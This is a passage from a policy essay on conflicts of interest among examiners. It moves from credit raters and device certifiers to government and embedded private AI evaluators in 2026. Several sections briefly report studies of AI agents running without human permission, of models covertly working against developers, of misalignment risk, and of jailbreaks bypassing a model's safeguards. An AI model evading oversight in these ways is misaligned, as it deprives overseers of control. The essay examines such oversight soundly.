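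One possible reason is that competition reduces the future profit a rating agency can expect from a reputation for accuracy, so the agency has less reason to protect that reputation. Defaults are also rare and may come years after a rating, so an agency can be lenient for a long time before anyone can prove it.

Fitch may instead have grown in industries where defaults were already hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn checked this and found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default no less well in the industries where Fitch grew. However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels. Whether competition inflated corporate ratings is therefore disputed.

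Evidence on governments' credit ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings.

These studies examine the number of competitors rather than who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a more direct study, which compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

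### Biased judgements that examiners believe

Laboratory experiments suggest that a tie to a client can change what an examiner honestly thinks, not just what they report. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) compared the public statements and private judgements of people linked to someone with a stake in the answer. Their private judgements leaned the same way as their public statements, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. The researchers concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

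This would explain why professionals can be sincerely offended when someone questions their independence. In an earlier paper on company auditors, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the process "moral seduction" and argue that the people affected often don't know how compromised they have become. Laboratory experiments can't reproduce a business relationship that lasts for years, so the bias could be stronger in real life. It could also be weaker if professional training helps.

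The Gujarat trial gave auditors better incentives and also broke their tie to the client. Together these changes removed most of the false reporting, so the trial did not test incentives alone and need not conflict with the laboratory result. The tasks also differed, because the Gujarat auditors reported pollution readings, which a second team could measure again ten days later. When an EPA scientist chooses which tested chemical best resembles a new one, a second expert can disagree but can't measure the right answer. Bonuses for accuracy are therefore likely to work much better for readings than for such judgements.

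### The hip implant that did not exist

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a high-risk medical device. The European Union leaves that decision to "notified bodies", organisations that governments authorise to certify products. Cohen (2012) explained this system in *Notified bodies*, part of an investigation by the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph. Certification by any one notified body opens the whole EU market, so a manufacturer can shop around.

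The journalists tested this with an invented metal-on-metal hip implant, based on a real device recalled worldwide for safety reasons. They posed as a Chinese manufacturer and approached 14 notified bodies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). They wrote in their file that tests had shown the implant released potentially toxic levels of metal into the body, as Medindia reported.

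Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave the product provisional approval. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* adds that one representative said they were on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and that the fee depended on whether the product passed. In Gujarat, the auditor's fee did not formally depend on the result, though the auditor could lose future work over a bad report.

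In response to the test, a spokesman for one certifier, SGS, said its technical review would have found the problem and led it to refuse certification, while another, ITC, said it had complied with the law, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. SGS had a point, because the reporters were mostly talking to people who wanted to sell a service, and a provisional approval is not a certificate. The test is good evidence that some certifiers advertised leniency, but it doesn't show how many dangerous implants they let through or how a certifier without competitors would have treated the same file.

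### What carries over to a state regulator

Unlike the customers of these private examiners, a drug company that dislikes the FDA's questions can't take its American application to another agency. Barahona and colleagues note that state inspectors in California rejected cars more than twice as often as private garages did, as they would expect if state inspectors behave like a firm without rivals. A government that wants strict review should therefore be wary of letting applicants choose among several examiners, as drug companies in Europe could and AI companies often can.

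But a regulator also depends on politicians, who set its budget and can replace its leaders, and its staff depend on managers, who decide who gets a promotion or a difficult file. These superiors can therefore play the role that the client plays in the experiments. If the laboratory finding applies to superiors too, a reviewer who works for a minister keen on national industry may come to see weak evidence as adequate without feeling any pressure. Surveys that ask about pressure would then miss part of the problem.

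Some of the Gujarat reforms could work inside a government agency. Managers could assign applications to qualified reviewers at random, so that nobody could steer a favoured product to a lenient reviewer. A budget fixed for several years, regardless of how many products the agency approved, would serve the same purpose as the central fund. A second team could review a random sample of applications without seeing the first team's conclusions. This would cost more than repeating a pollution reading, and the teams would sometimes disagree honestly, but it would be a warning sign if the first team consistently leaned further towards approval than the second.

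Other parts don't transfer well. An agency can't easily pay reviewers for accuracy when the harm from a bad drug may take ten years to appear. Random assignment also can't free a whole agency from its political superiors, because every reviewer works under the same government. The Gujarat researchers were also outside the relationship between plant and auditor. To protect a state regulator in the same way, someone outside the government's chain of command, such as a legislature or a court, would have to set and enforce the rules.

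The civil servants in the earlier cases were also more independent than Gujarat's auditors. Their salaries didn't depend on a particular client, and many objected openly when managers changed their findings. An 80 per cent fall in false reports is possible only where false reports are common, so similar reforms at the FDA or the EPA would probably have a much smaller effect.

None of these experiments tested the effect of a national competitiveness argument. The researchers changed or compared who chose the examiner, who paid, how many examiners competed and which side an examiner was linked to. A regulator could test the effect of such an argument on its own reviewers by using practice files that contain a known flaw, like the journalists' hip file. Asking reviewers for a private judgement as well as an official recommendation would show whether the argument changed what they believed or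 only what they recommended.

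## Government AI evaluators: mandate, leadership and the right to publish

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, government AI evaluators aren't funded by fees from the companies they test. But they depend on those companies for early access to models, and on politicians for money, leaders and permission to publish. At the American centre, both the leadership and the freedom to publish came into dispute in 2026.

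### From safety institute to "super intelligence" centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute's job was to advance the science of AI safety, which it took to cover risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

The Trump administration at first planned to keep "safety" in the AI Safety Institute's name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in May that a draft press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without the word, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation*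 (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had gone on "for far too long" under the guise of national security.

In 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By mid-October, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

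The second renaming changed little besides the centre's name. The tasks that SSTI, an association for technology-based economic development, listed in 2025 reappear in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre's mandate changed more in June 2025. Since then, it has had to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and its mission no longer includes individual rights. It also gained several jobs that have more to do with industry than with testing. It is companies' main point of contact in the federal government, and it must "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help to ensure American dominance of international standards.

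These jobs can conflict. If the centre finds that an American model could help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester should report it, but the report might also give European regulators a reason to restrict the model, which the centre is supposed to prevent. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar double role. However, no public case shows the AI centre softening a finding for this reason, and some advocates of AI safeguards welcomed the 2025 mission. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, describing the mission as a continuation of the institute's core work.

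The White House openly makes the competitiveness argument on the home page of *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*: "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." It adds that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits.

### Advice without a veto

Unlike the FDA, the centre can't stop a product from going on sale, so a developer could release a model the day after the centre called it dangerous. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that companies let the centre test their models voluntarily, and that nobody at those companies or elsewhere in the government has a legal duty to act on what it finds.

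The centre does not grant approvals, so it has no standard of evidence that a government could lower. A government can still weaken its work by shortening the time for tests, keeping the results from the public, or making decisions about models without involving the centre.

### Two directors and five agreements

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at the AI developer Anthropic, became the centre's director. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Two months earlier, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports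 that a federal judge found that label unconstitutional.

Having a director from one developer raises a fair question about bias, since the centre also tests that developer's rivals. But according to the available accounts, the dispute was about Anthropic and had little to do with competition with China.

Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. A Commerce Department spokesperson said Fall would "ensure America leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models", meaning the most advanced ones (MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*).

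Soon afterwards, the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let staff test models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The two older agreements had been renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In May, the Commerce Department removed the section about the three new agreements from its website without giving a reason.

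These agreements gave the centre much more access. But a company that dislikes a finding can decline to renew its agreement, so the centre has some reason to stay on good terms with the developers it tests.

### The June order and its 30 days

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It was partly a response to a model Anthropic had announced that spring, which was strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order invites developers to submit their most advanced models for classified government testing for up to 30 days before release.

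An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center, Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation. Media reports attributed the rejection largely to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March and who dropped his opposition once the period was shortened. The stated concern is close to a competitiveness argument, although it was about innovation in general and not a particular rival.

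Cutting 90 days to 30 meant the order called for less scrutiny than officials had first proposed. It still called for more than existed at the time, because the government had no such review before June.

Thirty days may be enough to measure what a model can do. The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, 22 days after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model on 16 June. But 30 days is short for anything more, because testers and the developer may disagree about how serious a flaw is, and owners of vulnerable software need time to repair it. The Brennan Center notes that nobody knows what happens if the 30 days run out first. Since the process is voluntary, a developer could presumably go ahead with a release, although it would risk angering the government.

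The order also moved the work away from the centre by putting the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of the classified tests and giving the Commerce Department only a consultative role. In the Brennan Center's judgement, the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead, and CISA has lost a third of its staff under Trump. The NSA has strong technical staff and can use intelligence that a civilian agency would not normally see. But its director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, so outsiders will find this testing much harder to check.

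### The halt to publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. The story, whose headline linked the pause to national-security concerns, relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

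Those concerns have some merit, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into software could help criminals and foreign governments. But this is a stronger reason to withhold the details than the overall conclusion. The centre could, for instance, publish its view that a model can attack well-defended networks but leave out how the attacks work.

The government restricted some American developers' models that same month, which also makes it hard to argue that it was simply protecting those developers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau apparently acted because another company had warned that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions. The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

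This restriction tightened control, but the expert staff had little part in it. The case shows that a government can be strict with companies and still disregard its own testers. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the restriction and that someone briefed Fall on its abilities, yet the evaluations appear to have had little influence. The outcome depended more on a contest among senior officials, Sacks and several business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access.

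Whitford (2026) reported in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that by early July, technology firms and policy groups were also worried about how little the government revealed about its assessments.

### A competitiveness argument for publishing

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the halt on competitiveness grounds. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he asked two White House officials to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help American researchers and companies build better models and tests. The centre had also publicly compared Chinese models with American ones, and had reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek so that American businesses could avoid them. His press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*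 (2026), refers to maintaining the country's "competitive edge".

In most of the earlier cases, people used the competitiveness argument against a safeguard, but Budd used it to defend one. His argument is stronger for some findings than for others. A report that a Chinese model is insecure helps American companies directly. A report that an American model is insecure could send customers to a rival in the short run, though it may help American companies over time by showing developers what to fix and giving customers a reason to trust favorable results. Anyone who valued publication only for its competitive benefits might therefore want to publish the first report and withhold the second.

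### What the centre has published since

The centre still published some work. On 17 July, NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment. A joint assessment with Britain of Moonshot's Kimi K3, another Chinese model, followed later that month. The centre's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The centre's NIST publications page also lists new advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

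So the Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), was too broad. But all three model assessments since the reported halt are of Chinese models. The publications page lists no full assessment of an American model since joint tests with Britain in late 2024, well before the halt. The centre may be giving its findings on American models to the developers in private, which could still make those models safer, but the public can't tell whether it is.

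CAISI's reports on Chinese models don't seem written to promote American ones. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) at its release. It rated the model's overall abilities as similar to those of an OpenAI model from six months earlier. It also found signs that GLM-5.2 resisted some attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models did, which an agency looking only for bad news about China would probably have left out.

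American developers can still use such reports. In an article on Anthropic's website, Fasano and colleagues cited the centre's findings on GLM-5.3 alongside their own tests, in which simple techniques got past that model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They concluded that the Chinese model gave attackers much more help. The centre's support makes that conclusion more credible than it would be from a competitor alone, but the centre has published no recent report on Anthropic's own models for comparison.

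The centre's latest assessments of Chinese models also reportedly no longer cover whether the models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points. The AI Action Plan had told the centre to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports of the omission (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026)) and asked Lutnick to explain it. Protecting American companies wouldn't explain the omission, because these findings would embarrass their Chinese rivals.

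### Closer to the White House

Fall left in July after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation and that an official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Khanna writes in one part of the letter that Fall resigned, but in another cites public reports that the White House "abruptly ousted" both Fall and Burns. There is much stronger evidence that Burns was removed than that Fall was. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent one within weeks but had not done so by early November.

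Meanwhile, the White House was taking more control of the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the move and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where decisions were made. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

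Critics fear that officials there could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry, but nobody has produced an example. It is also reasonable to argue that being there could help the centre. Its main weakness in June was that decision-makers paid it little attention, and staff who work beside them may get more attention and perhaps a larger budget.

The risk depends on what else the staff can do with a finding. An adviser who can publish can disagree with the president's aides on the public record. If those aides also control publication and appointments, the adviser has to persuade them or give up. An informal arrangement makes this worse because it leaves no document for Congress or an inspector general to examine if someone later alleges interference.

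### Britain's institute and the EU AI Office

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its focus to serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. Like the American centre, it cannot block a release, but it is much larger. According to Transformer, it has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the British budget at eight times the American one. The funding ratios differ because Transformer counts a temporary loan to the American centre, but both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

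The British institute also seems to have more influence. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre. This is a rough measure, because most of the American centre's tests were not public and it may report its findings privately or in classified form.

The British institute is close to politicians. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former official of the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director. Its example suggests that closeness to the head of government can give testers influence without stopping them from publishing. But no British government has yet had to choose in public between the institute's findings and a national champion, because most of the leading developers it tests are American.

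The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the other two lack. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from these developers, test their models, fine them, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The office both enforces the rules and promotes AI development in Europe.

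The competitiveness argument has affected a different part of the same law, the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. It presented the delay as part of a package to cut companies' costs and make Europe more competitive. Another reason was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance weren't ready. The delay doesn't remove the requirements or the Commission's powers over the most capable models.

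### Writing the centre into law

The American centre exists at the commerce secretary's discretion, and a later secretary could close it. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft bill from June, would establish it in law. The centre would stay inside NIST, test American and foreign models under voluntary agreements, and take part whenever the White House convened agencies to discuss AI policy. Its director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

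Supporters say a legal basis would protect the centre from a hostile administration and help it recruit. The FDA's priority vouchers showed how easily a programme with no basis in statute can fade when its sponsor leaves. The seat at White House discussions would also address the problem that arose in June 2026, when others made the decisions.

The draft bill would do less for the centre's technical independence. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have neither a fixed term nor protection against dismissal, so the White House could have removed Burns just as quickly. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to, and a director who could be dismissed at any time might not resist pressure to withhold them. The bill would also write the double mandate into law by requiring the centre both to measure AI's risks and to ensure continued American leadership.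 This section of the bill would expire after five years.

A confidentiality clause could widen the gap between what the public learns about Chinese and American models. The centre could not disclose a company's information without that company's consent, and no government could use the information to regulate the company's related activity. Developers would probably share more on those terms, which would help the testers. But a company might try to block publication of a damaging test result by claiming that it relied on confidential information. The centre can download a Chinese open-weight model and publish whatever it finds.

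### Where the centre should sit

The Commerce Department's mission is to promote economic growth, and some members of Congress think that could conflict with safety testing. The draft bill would let the secretary study moving the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the department or to a separate agency within it. The Great American AI Act, a more ambitious draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would move the centre out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. Transformer's sources said some lawmakers had also discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State.

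Each alternative has a drawback:

- The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with weapons risks, but it also has a long history of promoting the technologies it oversees.
- The Department of War knows military uses well, but it buys AI from the companies it would be testing and has been in a legal fight with one of them.
- The State Department has diplomatic expertise that would help with joint tests abroad, but foreign policy could then influence which findings it was willing to publish.

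Keeping the centre in NIST also has advantages. NIST specialises in measurement, it doesn't regulate the companies that share their models with it, and Budd described its experts as a trusted resource for developers. Moving the centre would also take staff time when the centre has little to spare. A separate agency with its own budget and a director on a fixed term would address the conflict more directly than a transfer to another department with its own aims.

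### Paying for it

The centre had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The think tank IFP estimated what the centre would need to carry out its tasks under the AI Action Plan, and based its estimate on interviews with evaluation organisations and the staffing of similar bodies.

| Funding for the US centre | $ million a year |
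|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | 15 |
| House Science Committee draft | 20 |
| IFP's estimate for a limited centre | 26 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | 27 |
| IFP's estimate for all its tasks | 84 |

IFP was arguing for a larger budget, and its estimate depends on how much the centre should take on. A limited centre could run basic tests on new models but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. IFP also calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. Britain's higher budget in dollars is a better guide than that figure, because the cost of testing a model doesn't grow with the size of the government.

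The Obernolte and Trahan draft would authorise $100 million. When Transformer reported on it, they had not introduced it, and it had lost most Democrats' support because of a clause overriding state AI laws. Members of the science committee tried to add more money to their own bill in June, but a House rule capped the funding at $20 million.

More money would pay for more thorough tests and help the centre compete for staff with AI companies, which can easily outbid it, but it would not oblige anyone to take the results into account. The source of the money also matters. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a NIST Foundation through which companies and charities could fund fellowships and partnerships at the centre. Congress would still pay for the centre's core work, but AI developers could become donors to the body that tests their models, which would give the centre a new reason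 to worry about offending them.

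## Private AI evaluators and the companies they test

Private organisations also test advanced AI models, but they usually need the developer's permission to see a model before release. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of skills such as hacking, planning laboratory work and deceiving the people who oversee the model. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices, on quite different terms.

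### Evaluators without fees

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests whether AI models could do serious damage by acting on their own. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for this work, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free access to their models. It raises money from donors instead. In late 2025, it told them that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in the following year (METR, 2025).

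METR refuses fees, which removes the link between pay and findings that compromised Gujarat's auditors, but it still depends on companies for access. It lists 15 evaluations of particular models or groups of models, 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download. An American company can't stop METR from testing a model already on sale, but it can withhold unreleased models and internal records, which reveal far more.

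METR has been frank about how this affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the report. However, until a company had approved the use of its own confidential information, it could withdraw without the public finding out.

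METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships influenced smaller decisions. It did not contest every redaction, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but it needs a developer's goodwill to see almost anything confidential, whereas an FDA reviewer can see trial data without the drug company's goodwill.

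### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would provide the first team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the evaluators have company equipment and can use internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

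Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

The comparison with banking is weak in one respect, because bank supervisors work for the state and a bank can't remove them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small to check Anthropic, too close to it, and there only as long as Anthropic wants it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would normally have to step aside. The objection is serious because a sincere evaluator can be biased without knowing it. But few people know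 how to assess these models, and many of them have friends or former colleagues at the companies, so a strict rule against such ties could exclude much of the available expertise.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-level access on 12 September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
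- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

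NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees, writing in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares three of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
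|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| What the company may redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
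| What the evaluator may reveal | That the company redacted material, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions limit its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This is a large gap because a developer's strongest models may be unreleased. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can appeal to that committee in a dispute. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it is part of the organisation that Transluce is examining.

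Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This unusual rule guards against gossip and misunderstandings. But investigators learned about the pressure on EPA scientists largely from interviews, and an engineer's account of a rushed safety test could be just as hard to prove from documents.

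The right to explain such limits proved useful within three weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described work on training, testing and internal use. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that outside researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The dispute is too recent to settle, but Apollo was willing to criticise its host in public while most of the assessment was still to come.

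### Disagreeing with Anthropic in public

METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026, it published a review finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from AI models automating research (METR, 2026). It also published an updated version that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and explained how the two reviews differed, so readers could see what METR had thought before Anthropic responded.

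METR's next review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples in the private version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

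This review appeared five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, but the reviewers did not have that access and worked only from the company's internal report. The older terms they worked under let Anthropic block publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, although the review contained strong criticism, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Anthropic may have let the criticism through out of principle or because a veto would have looked terrible, and a single case isn't enough to tell which.

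A reviewer who has only the company's report also depends on the company to find and disclose its own failures. In the same August report, Anthropic disclosed that for about 11 months it had not run its bioweapon filters on conversations with contractors. An evaluator with access to internal systems might have found the lapse earlier.

The first test of deeper access came on 5 November, with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold in July. The public version of Anthropic's report said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version called a speed-up of more than a factor of two plausible, as Brinsa explained in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).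 METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

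Anthropic's reason is partly a competitiveness argument, since the information could help its rivals. It is also a safety argument, because techniques that speed up AI research could intensify a race that Amodei considers dangerous. Outsiders can't tell how much each concern mattered without seeing the redacted material. The redactions also make METR's judgement hard to check. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent group might have read it differently.

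Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this matters more in AI than in an established field. An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Until they do, Cotra argues, other researchers need to see the evidence and not just an auditor's verdict. Anthropic responds to such demands by saying that some of its information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A developer could share information that might help malicious actors with a small group of outside experts, but it has a weaker case for withholding facts merely because a competitor would like to know them.

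In both autumn reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning while agreeing that the risk was low. A much harder test would come if evaluators concluded that the risk was high and that Anthropic should delay a profitable model. They could probably say so publicly, but they would have no power to stop the release.

### The White House pact

At the end of September 2026, President Trump announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI. The companies agreed to keep strong internal controls, fix problems promptly and work with outside auditors. The auditors would check that the controls worked and that models did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

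Trump called the pact "morally binding". It has no penalties, and companies appear free to choose their auditors and to keep the findings secret. Trump also promised a board to oversee AI safety but did not name its members.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since linked their embedded evaluators to a White House accord, evidently the same one. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's narrower programme may well satisfy the accord, though it falls short of Altman's promise. If so, a company can comply by giving outsiders anything from a few weeks with selected records to an employee's view of the whole business. The accord may still have done some good by making it awkward for a signatory to have no outside evaluator.

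### Safeguards that depend on rivals

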